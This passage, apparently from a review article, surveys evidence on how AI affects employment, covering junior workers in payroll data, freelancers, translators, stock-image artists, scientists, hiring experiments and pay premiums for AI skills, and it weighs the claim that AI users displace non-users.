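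The cuts at adopting firms are also too small to account for the shortfall in the payroll data. If juniors are spread evenly across firms, a 9% reduction at firms with 16% of the jobs amounts to about 1.4% of all junior jobs. The two studies define young workers, occupations and periods differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, either many firms that never advertised for an AI specialist have also cut back on juniors, or much of the shortfall has other causes.

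Other firm-level results are more favourable to beginners. Baird and colleagues, in a 2026 study cited by Meng and Chen, found a positive link between firms' adoption of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and entry-level hiring. In Denmark, young workers' share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. These findings need not contradict those of Hosseini and Lichtinger, because giving programmers an assistant may be quite different from hiring a specialist to rebuild a firm's operations around AI.

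### Why comparing firms can mislead

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and employment at those that do may already be changing differently from employment at other firms. A growing firm has money to spend on new tools, which can make AI appear to create jobs. AI can also appear to destroy jobs if a firm that has already decided to manage with fewer juniors buys it to help do so. Such bias is less likely if adopters and non-adopters had similar employment trends before adoption, but a firm may still have changed its hiring plans at the time it adopted AI.

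Adoption is also hard to observe. When it is measured by job advertisements, a law firm that has never advertised for an AI specialist counts as a non-adopter even if all its associates use ChatGPT on their own. Such errors usually make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. Firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI, long before they buy any, have the same effect.

The most serious problem is that firms compete. Suppose two translation agencies employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins clients from the other. It grows to 104 employees, while its rival shrinks to 90. A researcher comparing the two would find that job growth was 14 percentage points higher at the agency that adopted AI, even though their combined employment fell from 200 to 194. Some of the people who lose their jobs at the second agency may be keen AI users.

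The comparison can also show a large gap when few jobs have disappeared, if the juniors whom adopters no longer hire find similar jobs at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore warn against applying their 9% to the whole economy. The main payroll sample also omits new businesses, since it follows only firms that existed throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs.

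### What a finding of no effect rules out

Most studies that compare whole occupations, with workers of all ages, have found no clear fall in employment in occupations highly exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale University found none, and Peter McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in those occupations. These results could mean that AI has eliminated few jobs, or that the data are too noisy to show the losses.

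Meng and Chen tried to work out which job losses these results rule out. American workers report that AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an average occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about 2,000. Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3% more in highly exposed occupations than in others, but the confidence interval ran from 5.0% less to 7.6% more, so the comparison could easily miss a 2% loss.

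Highly exposed occupations use more AI than average, so they should save more time and could lose more jobs. Meng and Chen allow for this by relating job losses to the hours people spend using AI. People report saving about 0.36 hours (22 minutes) for every hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. The survey data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%, so the Budget Lab's comparison cannot rule out that employers have done this.

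In an occupation where workers use AI for 10% of their hours, full conversion would cut employment by roughly 3.6%, and the data are consistent with a cut of up to roughly 3.9%. A second comparison, based on earlier work by Chandar, is less precise, with an upper bound of 0.45 compared with a benchmark of 0.35.

None of this is evidence that the cuts have happened. The best estimate from the Budget Lab comparison is a slight gain in jobs, and the upper bound only just exceeds the benchmark. An earlier version of one calculation excluded full conversion, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen ran far more simulations. They also chose several of their methods after seeing the results, and assumed that people's hours of AI use rise in proportion to their occupation's exposure. On those assumptions, the data still exclude much larger losses, such as one hour of employment for every hour of AI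 use.

AI could replace more workers than the reported time savings would account for, even if employers converted all of those savings into job cuts. For example, an agent that handles customers' questions unattended may replace staff without saving the remaining workers any time.

The shortfall among young workers is consistent with these null results. If people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them lowers its total employment by less than 2%. A comparison of total employment must be able to detect a loss that small to settle whether beginners are losing jobs.

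### New graduates

Studies of recent graduates, who should be the people most affected, have produced conflicting results. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The result held when they included those who want a job but do not count as unemployed.

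A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compares graduates by subject. Those from the most exposed subjects had an initial employment rate 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate misses that kind of loss, because someone who trained as a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. An average over all graduates also hides poor outcomes in a few subjects. The unemployment figures are evidence against a general crisis among graduates, but only weak evidence that graduates from exposed subjects are getting the careers they studied for.

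### Counting layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses jobs that companies leave unfilled when workers leave. The payroll studies suggest that this is closer to how most of the adjustment happens. Goldman's model put the net loss higher, at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

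The count can also be too high, because it depends on what companies choose to tell the public. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that does not do the work those employees did. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, says that even where AI has not replaced the person, the money for the job has gone to AI.

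Challenger's monthly figures swing widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI certainly did not become less capable over those five months. A few large announcements, or a change in the reasons companies like to give, can move the figures that much, so they are a poor guide to the trend.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss in California using claims for unemployment benefits, which do not depend on press releases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in work exposed to AI. Established workers may therefore face some risk, even if reduced hiring accounts for most of the change nationally.

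Estimates of missing jobs are meant to include jobs lost through reduced hiring, which layoff counts leave out. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

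The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on a forecast, unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count. The researchers extended the growth of 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. If white-collar employment growth would have slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for reasons other than AI, there would be no shortfall. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They also found that the share of entry-level job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole. That comparison is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million estimate, though it is also only a correlation.

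### Applicants instead of refusers

In these records, experienced people mostly keep their jobs, and the clearest losses are among people in their early twenties who have not been hired. Few of them are likely to have refused to use AI, since the South Korean survey found that workers in their twenties were much more likely to use it than those in their fifties. The saying suggests that professionals who refuse to use AI lose their jobs to colleagues who use it. If that were the main reason for losing work, older workers should have lost more.

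This counts against the saying without refuting it. Age is only a rough proxy for AI use, and the payroll records would look the same if every young person who missed out had been a non-user. A senior employee using AI may also now do the work a junior used to do, in which case a person using AI did take the job. The job advertisements that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied show that tasks have left junior jobs, but not whether a senior colleague, AI alone or nobody now does them. Even if a senior colleague does, the junior applicant's problem was a lack of experience, which a course in AI would not have given her.

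Learning AI may help an applicant get one of the 89 jobs that remain of a possible 110, but it restores the other 21 only if employers create more jobs because beginners are better prepared. Beginners who are never hired also miss the practice that seems to protect more senior workers.

Senior workers' job security has not been tested much so far, because employers have been slow to dismiss anyone. Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The bank also finds that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In a recession, managers would have to choose whom to keep, and a senior worker's refusal to use AI might start to count against her.

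Experience may also be worth less to someone who has to look for a new job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over suffer most.

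## Freelancers, translators, artists and scientists: work counted piece by piece

Freelancers have to find new work every few weeks, so a change in what clients want affects them sooner than it affects employees. Online marketplaces also record every contract or sale. Most of these records don't show who used AI, but one large marketplace makes sellers label their AI images, and researchers have found ways to detect AI use in scientific papers.

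### Fewer jobs for writers and designers

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, writers, editors and proofreaders had 2% fewer monthly jobs and 5.2% lower monthly earnings, relative to freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less. Jobs and earnings fell by almost exactly as much for designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022.

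Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, found much larger falls when they counted job postings. They sorted more than three million postings from an unnamed platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. In the 12 groups where they judged that ChatGPT could replace the freelancer, postings fell by 25% relative to groups it did not affect. Most of that relative fall came from growing demand for other skills, as postings in the 12 groups themselves fell by only 7%.

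| Kind of work | Change in postings relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Writing "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | −52% |
| Translating western European languages | −23% |
| Machine learning | +24% |
| Building AI chatbots | +179% |

The falls were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Postings for novices also declined in fields where ChatGPT mainly helps the worker, such as programming.

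The two studies differ partly because one counts job postings and the other counts hires, and because Hui and colleagues stopped only five months after ChatGPT's release. Their sample also included only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023. It leaves out anyone who had given up and closed their account, which probably makes their estimate too small.

The losses have kept growing. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts held by 49,610 freelancers up to March 2026. They estimate that contracts per freelancer in the most exposed kinds of work fell by 7.0% relative to unexposed work over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and by 9.6% in the final year. Their data also leave out closed accounts.

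### Highly rated freelancers lost work too

In the payroll records, experienced employees mostly kept their jobs, but a good track record protected freelancers much less. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, success rates, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found no sign that better freelancers lost less. Those with higher past earnings lost more, though many of the differences on the other measures could be due to chance.

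Siddiq and Zhang found a similar pattern over a longer period. They estimated how much each freelancer's skills, education, work history and reviews had raised demand for their work before ChatGPT, and used these estimates to divide the freelancers into a stronger and a weaker half. After its release, demand for the stronger half fell by 6.2% relative to the weaker half in the most exposed work, beyond any such change in unexposed work. The relative fall was 10.3% in the final year. Demand also moved from freelancers with high hourly rates to those with low ones, by 7.9% in the final year.

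One likely reason is that AI helps weaker workers more, as several trials found. If clients expect similar work from everyone, they have less reason to pay extra for a freelancer with many good reviews. Or they may be comparing an expert's fee with the price of a chatbot. Siddiq and Zhang had only the hourly rate that each freelancer posted in March 2026, so they would count someone who had cut her rate to keep her clients as cheap throughout. Part of the shift could therefore come from falling prices rather than from clients choosing different people. This is less likely because Siddiq and Zhang report that rates change little over time.

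Experience counts for more inside a firm than on a freelance platform, perhaps because an employer knows what its senior staff can do beyond the current task, while a platform client usually buys one well-defined piece of work from a stranger.

### Freelancers who adopted AI

Neither of these Upwork studies shows who used AI, so the declines could have affected only non-users or everyone. Teutloff and colleagues cite one study that did separate users from non-users, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), which found that freelancers who worked with AI attracted more jobs. This supports the saying, although freelancers who took up AI within months of ChatGPT's release were probably quicker to pursue new work of any kind.

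In the same study, Liu and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the monthly value of transactions in this market by 31.5%. Clients left almost at once but freelancers left slowly, so more freelancers competed for each remaining job. The researchers suggest that freelancers tolerated the extra competition because AI let them work faster. An AI user could therefore win a larger share of the work and still earn less than before.

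Job postings give some idea of what skill with AI is worth. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, looked at Upwork postings that asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. Fixed budgets for these jobs were about 52% higher than for other jobs in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour on these jobs worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

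AI skills therefore seem to get freelancers larger projects but almost no extra pay per hour. Larger projects still help a freelancer who is short of work. But the category includes people who build chatbots and leaves out a copywriter who quietly uses ChatGPT for an ordinary article, so we learn little from it about most users. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if freelancers believe that AI skills pay.

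Interviews suggest why adopting AI may not raise a freelancer's income. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used AI for their work, and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of the 16 expected it to replace someone else, such as beginners or people in other fields.

One of them, a former designer, said his community had an unwritten rule that nobody would make a logo for less than five dollars. People were now charging one to three dollars, which he blamed on inexperienced newcomers, design templates and AI. Another freelancer said that clients justified low offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Hasan calls this an "adoption bind," in which each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, while rivals' and clients' use of the same tools pushes prices down.

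This is close to Cochrane's treadmill, except that a client can also get a lower price just by threatening to use AI. But only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan offers the idea for others to test with data on what clients pay.

### Translators and their clients

Translators have faced this kind of competition for longer, because free machine translation existed well before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translator employment declined where people used the app more. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives the total as about 28,000 fewer positions than there would have been without the app, which is an estimate and not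 a count of dismissals.

Most people who use a translation app are presumably not translators, so the study mainly shows what happens when potential clients translate for themselves. It provides little evidence about competition between translators who use AI and those who do not.

Platform data show that the losses continued after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average. Translation has the highest exposure score in Siddiq and Zhang's data, so their 9.6% is the closest figure for recent years, although they estimated it across all kinds of work rather than for translation alone.

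These averages don't show whether translators who use AI kept their income. Suppose half of all translators use AI and average income falls by 10%. Everyone may have lost 10%, or users may have lost nothing while non-users with the same starting income lost 20%. Learning AI would protect a translator's income only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need the kind of data on translators that Denmark has on employees.

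Many translators who use AI now correct machine drafts, which the trade calls post-editing. Whether they earn as much as before depends on the rate and on how much work they can get. If an agency pays 60% of the full rate per word for post-editing, a translator has to edit 67% more words an hour to earn the same hourly pay, and she needs 67% more words from clients to earn the same each week. If her clients send only 25% more, she earns 75% of her old income (1.25 × 0.6), however fast she works. The time she saves makes up for the lost income only if she can fill it with other paid work.

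### An image marketplace that admitted AI work

The best evidence on users and non-users comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest marketplaces for them. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them, but it continued to ban AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. This made it possible to compare searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images could now appear, with searches for brands such as Starbucks, where they could not.

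Their data cover 1,841 search terms, about 3.3 million images and 62,124 artists. The marketplace sets the same price for all images, so AI users could not undercut anyone. It checks submissions for undeclared AI and suspends artists who lie about it. Buyers can see which images are labelled as AI-made.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the latest estimates of how markets that allowed AI changed compared with those that did not.

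| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Non-users clearly lost sales while AI users gained them. Some of the 29% decline may reflect artists who adopted AI rather than gave up, because an artist who switched entirely to AI also disappears from the second column. The researchers believe that weaker artists stopped, which would explain why the quality of the remaining images rose.

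Dividing the figures by one another gives rough averages per artist. Artists who still worked without AI each produced about 20% more images and sold about as many as before. Across all artists, output per person rose by about 60% and sales per person by about 24%. Because prices were fixed, competition led artists to produce more images for each sale rather than lower their prices.

It is less clear how much of the AI users' gain came from non-users. For every 100 images the marketplace sold before, it sold about 182 afterwards, 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28, so at most about a quarter of the AI image sales replaced non-AI sales, and the rest were new.

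That share depends on when each image sold, but the data show only whether it has ever sold. Goldberg and Lam assume that any sale happened in the image's first month. When they spread sales over a longer period in the 2025 version of the study, the rise in total sales shrank from about 48% to 13%, while unaided images still lost about a third of their sales. On those figures, nearly three-quarters of AI images' sales could have replaced sales of unaided images. The loss to non-users is therefore much more certain than the growth of the market. Some of that growth may also have come from rival marketplaces, where other artists would have lost sales.

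Buyers got more images to choose from, and better ones, judging by how likely similar images had been to sell in the past. But many of the AI images resemble one another, which Goldberg thinks may limit their value. Artists working without AI moved into niches.

Illustrators made similar changes on Pixiv, a site where artists post their work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrations attracted fewer bookmarks after AI arrived. Bookmarks are not income, but they help artists find paying fans. Illustrators who drew characters from series such as *Pokémon* posted less if AI images of the same series were common. Illustrators more exposed to AI also avoided the tags that AI images used most and drew characters from a wider range of series.

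Artists as a whole have fared better than these sites suggest. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares more and less exposed artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024. It reports little evidence that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023, and mixed evidence on employment. Stock images and fan art are easy to generate and replace, so they are a poor guide to what happens to other artists, such as art directors.

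### Scientists who use AI publish more

Scientists compete for readers, funding and senior posts more than for customers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 41.3 million papers for those whose research involved AI. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. Much of the AI in them is therefore older data-analysis software rather than chatbots.

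According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, receive nearly five times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier.

AI is unlikely to have caused all of this. Scientists in large, well-funded laboratories have better access to data and computers, and would probably publish more anyway. Identifying users by their papers can also create a gap even where AI has no effect. Suppose every paper has a 10% chance of involving AI, and one such paper is enough to count its author as a user. A scientist with two papers has a 19% chance of being counted as a user, and one with 20 papers has an 88% chance. Users would appear far more productive because scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as users. A difference-in-differences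 comparison would be a better test.

Even if scientists who use AI have a real advantage, that would not prove that they displace non-users, since journals can publish more papers. Senior posts and readers' attention are scarcer, so if AI speeds up its users' promotion, some non-users may have to wait longer for their own laboratory.

Hao and colleagues also found that, across science as a whole, AI use shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63% and their engagement with one another by 22%. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* explains that AI may draw researchers towards fields with plenty of data. As with the stock images, individuals produce more, but much of the extra work falls in the same areas. Scientists who work without AI may face less competition in fields where data are scarce, though they may also have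 fewer readers there.

### When clients do the work themselves

The stock image marketplace comes closest to the saying, since artists who used AI took sales from artists who did not. Buyers could have generated images themselves, but Goldberg and Lam think few did, because buyers pay the marketplace mainly for images from a reputable source with the copyright settled.

Someone who can use ChatGPT to write a product description has less reason to pay a freelancer for it. Chin and colleagues compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled but only 1.3% of Upwork postings. In the two years from early 2023, content writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation, which people rarely attempt in ChatGPT, grew as a share of postings.

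In 43 of the 63 kinds of work compared, share on Upwork fell if the work was relatively common in ChatGPT and rose if it was relatively rare there. The other 20 did not fit this pattern, including web development, which accounts for under 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations yet lost more share on Upwork than any other category between early 2025 and early 2026. Clients may be building websites with other AI tools, or their needs may have changed.

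Like the typists, freelancers cannot win back work that clients now do themselves. The evidence that prices fell for AI users and non-users alike is thin, and comes mostly from Hasan's interviews and the shift towards cheaper freelancers on Upwork.

Some of the work comes back in a different form. One of Hasan's interviewees, a web developer, said clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. Finishing it takes a fairly senior developer, so a beginner who knows the same AI tools as the client may have little to offer.

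## Hiring experiments and job advertisements

Hiring is a direct test of the claim that workers who use AI displace those who do not, because an employer who fills a vacancy has to choose between people. Researchers can also avoid selection bias by inventing applicants who differ only in their AI skills.

### Recruiters choosing between invented CVs

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with experience of hiring, nearly all of them in Britain and the United States. The participants chose 22,195 times which of two candidates they would rather interview for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Some CVs did not mention AI, while others listed relevant AI skills, such as automated reporting for an office assistant, either as a plain statement or with a certificate from LinkedIn,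 a university or a technology company.

Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal rival by about 8 to 15 percentage points, from the 50% expected if recruiters did not care about those skills. The effect was largest for software engineers, who were chosen about 60% of the time when they only stated that they had AI skills and just over 70% of the time when they had a LinkedIn certificate. Some of the engineers' skills involved building AI software, so recruiters may have wanted people who develop AI as well as people who use it. Stating AI skills without a certificate made almost no difference for graphic designers. About 44% of the recruiters who assessed designers expressed negative views of AI skills, compared with 22% of those who assessed engineers.

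Certificates generally added little to a plain statement. Stephany and colleagues make an exception for office assistants without a degree, whose chance of an interview rose by up to 25 percentage points with a university certificate. But a plain statement multiplied this group's odds of an interview by about 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the university certificate, and chance could easily explain the difference. LinkedIn and company certificates did worse than the plain statement. A course may still be worth taking for what it teaches, since an employer can test candidates at the interview.

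AI skills also helped older applicants. Candidates aged about 60 won 30% to 38% of comparisons with candidates aged about 32 when neither listed AI skills. Older engineers and office assistants with a university or company certificate in AI won roughly half.

The benefit of AI skills depended on how often the recruiter used AI. Recruiters who used it at least weekly chose engineers with AI skills in nearly 75% of comparisons. Those who used it monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills in only about 50% to 55%, whatever the job.

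Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the study, and Microsoft sells AI tools. The recruiters were also answering a survey, so a bad choice had no consequences for them. When two CVs are otherwise equal, even a slight preference for AI skills decides the choice. The result therefore shows how many recruiters prefer AI skills, but not how much experience or education they would give up to get them. Because each recruiter had to choose exactly one candidate, any advantage for candidates with AI skills had to come at the expense of those without, and the experiment could not show whether AI skills lead employers to interview more people.

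### Applications to real vacancies

Employers with real vacancies have shown less interest in AI qualifications. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent 1,185 applications to British employers and added advanced AI qualifications to a random selection of the CVs. The qualifications made no statistically significant difference to the overall chance of an interview. With roughly 600 CVs in each group, the study could easily have missed an increase of two or three percentage points.

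The qualifications seemed to help in two of the six fields. According to *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), an economics blog post about the study, 16% of marketing applicants with AI qualifications got an interview, against 7% of those without. In engineering, it was 10% against 4%. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level, but both were when the researchers also counted other positive replies, such as requests for more information. The post warns against reading much into this, because testing many groups will produce some significant differences by chance.

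Firpo and colleagues also surveyed more than 700 people with hiring experience to check whether employers had overlooked the qualifications. The respondents noticed the qualifications and took them as a sign of better technical skills but weaker social skills. Employers may therefore rate AI skills highly in a survey but still not invite candidates who have them to interview, which is a reason to be cautious about the survey by Stephany and colleagues.

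*Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024) found a much larger effect. Between August and December 2022, Drydakis's team applied to 1,338 firms in England on behalf of economics students from the same university. Each firm received one application from a student who had taken a module on AI in business and one from a student who had taken a similar module without AI. The students with the AI module got interviews at 52% of the firms, and the others at 30%. At 329 firms, only the student with the AI module got an interview, and at 30, only the other student did. The students with the AI module also got interviews for jobs that paid about 10% more per hour. Most of the advantage came from large firms.

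But only four students took part, two men and two women. Drydakis matched each pair on age, grades, schooling and hobbies, and 85 managers who rated the applications beforehand found no significant difference in quality. Even so, if one student's CV was slightly more appealing for some other reason, the same advantage would have appeared in hundreds of applications. Firpo and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the AI qualifications to otherwise identical CVs, so their result deserves more weight.

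Both studies are also old. Firpo and colleagues sent their applications in 2021, and Drydakis finished a month after ChatGPT came out. The AI skills on these CVs were mostly in analysing data with machine learning. Few applicants had such skills, and few colleagues would have used them every day. Neither study shows whether an employer in 2026 would reject an accountant who does not use a chatbot.

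Larger trials may resolve that. Cao (2026), in *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, registered a plan to send employers 50,000 invented applications between February and August 2026. Li, Ma and Xu (2024), in *A Field Experiment on the Hiring Gap in AI Skills and Gender*, planned to send 10,000 to employers in China, randomly varying the applicants' AI skills and sex. Neither registration lists results.

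### Higher pay in job advertisements

Job advertisements seem to offer a simpler measure of what AI skills are worth. Stephany and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bone and colleagues, which found that advertisements asking for AI skills offered about 20% more pay than those for comparable jobs. This is a difference between advertised jobs, and a worker who learns AI may not get a 20% rise.

The premium can exist even if no employer pays more for AI skills. Suppose banks pay data analysts $100,000 and charities pay them $60,000, whether or not they use AI. If banks place 75% of the advertisements that ask for AI skills but 37.5% of the others, average pay is $90,000 in the first group and $75,000 in the second. The advertisements then show a 20% premium for AI skills, although an analyst at a charity who learned AI would earn more only if the skill got her a job at a bank.

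Researchers can compare jobs with the same title in the same industry, but advertisements contain little information about how good the employer is or how experienced the successful applicant will be. In *Returns to AI skills*, Hellsten (2024) studied the earnings of people hired for jobs that required AI skills. They earned more than others, partly because many of the jobs were in high-wage industries. But moving into such a job did not bring an additional rise in pay, which suggests that many of these people were already well paid.

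The premium was also larger for people who develop AI than for those who use it. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas and Santangelo, 2025) found that European programmers who wrote AI software earned significantly more than comparable programmers who did not. The researchers could not explain much of the gap with the data they had. A lawyer who takes a course in using ChatGPT does not learn to write AI software, so these programmers' pay is a poor guide to what she might earn.

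Evidence closer to ordinary use suggests a much smaller benefit. On Upwork, jobs that involved AI skills paid only about 1.5% more per hour, and Danish employees saw no gain in pay from using chatbots. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, linked German job advertisements to employment records from 2017 to 2023. They found no meaningful job losses or productivity gains, on average, where employers' demand for AI skills grew. Workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, while those without it often lost. If this still holds, an accountant may get more out of AI by deepening their knowledge of accounting than by taking another AI course.

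### What happens when everyone has the skill

The hiring advantage from AI skills shrinks as more applicants acquire them. Suppose an employer will interview one of ten applicants, and is 1.5 times as likely to pick a given applicant with AI skills as a given applicant without them. That ratio corresponds to winning 60% of the comparisons in the experiment by Stephany and colleagues.

| Applicants with AI skills | Chance of an interview for each applicant with AI skills | Chance of an interview for each applicant without |
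|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | – | 10% |
| 1 of 10 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 10.0% | – |

The first applicant to learn AI becomes 4.3 percentage points more likely to get an interview, and each rival becomes about half a point less likely. Once nine have learned it, their chances are hardly better than when nobody had, and the remaining non-user has lost almost a third of her original chance. As with the translators, the gap between users and non-users remains, but almost all of it now comes from the non-user's loss. She would need about 45% more applications to get as many interviews as before, which is a serious disadvantage but does not shut her out of the occupation.

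The premium in advertisements should shrink for similar reasons. Employers pay extra for a skill that few people have, and a skill that takes a few days to learn will not stay rare for long. Building AI systems takes much longer to learn, so the premium for that skill may last. Employers may also stop mentioning AI once they expect everyone to use it, much as they rarely ask for experience with email. Advertisements that don't mention AI would then be for AI users too, so comparing them with those that do would no longer show what the skill is worth.

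Claims of AI skills on CVs are likely to lose value even faster. In the recruiters' experiment, a plain statement worked about as well as a certificate, and even people who have barely used AI can add such a statement. Something similar has happened to cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that an AI writing tool on an online labour platform made letters fit the advertised job much better, and they found suggestive evidence that it helped workers get replies. According to Stephany and colleagues, the tool also narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. A good letter is therefore weaker evidence of a good writer. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* describes experiments at Tilburg University that point to the same problem, even though they used an early version of ChatGPT.

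Two things could slow the decline. Recruiters who use AI themselves care more about AI skills when they hire, and more recruiters are likely to start using it. New tools also keep appearing, so applicants who know the latest ones may keep an advantage for a while.

### Looking lazy or less competent

Employers may want people with AI skills and still think less of someone for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested this in four experiments with 4,439 participants. Their earlier summary, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), gives some of the results. Employees expected to seem lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. Other participants did rate AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than people who had other help or none. In a hiring task where participants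 had a stake in choosing well, those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

The psychology news site PsyPost reports that Reif became interested in the question after employees told her they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, even when they had no complaints about its output. People sometimes see asking for help as a weakness, and the researchers suspected that they see using AI the same way. But AI seems to carry an extra stigma. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that people judged AI users more harshly than those who had asked a colleague or used other software.

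A similar penalty appears even among engineers. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to review a piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written. Everyone saw the same code, but only some read that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

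Women may also be judged more harshly for using AI to apply for jobs. In a company survey described by Fortune (2026), people who read a CV written with AI's help were twice as likely to doubt the applicant's competence if it carried a woman's name. One respondent wrote that the applicant "can't even write a CV herself". Stephany and colleagues found no such disadvantage for women who listed AI among their skills. The results may differ because their recruiters were judging a qualification, while the people in the company survey were judging whether the applicant had done her own work.

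### How AI skills can help and AI use can hurt

The same distinction helps reconcile the hiring experiments with the penalty. On a CV, AI skills add to the candidate's other skills, but when a reviewer learns that AI helped write a piece of code, the reviewer gives some of the credit to the tool. An engineer could therefore get an interview because she lists AI skills, and later get less credit for each program she writes with AI.

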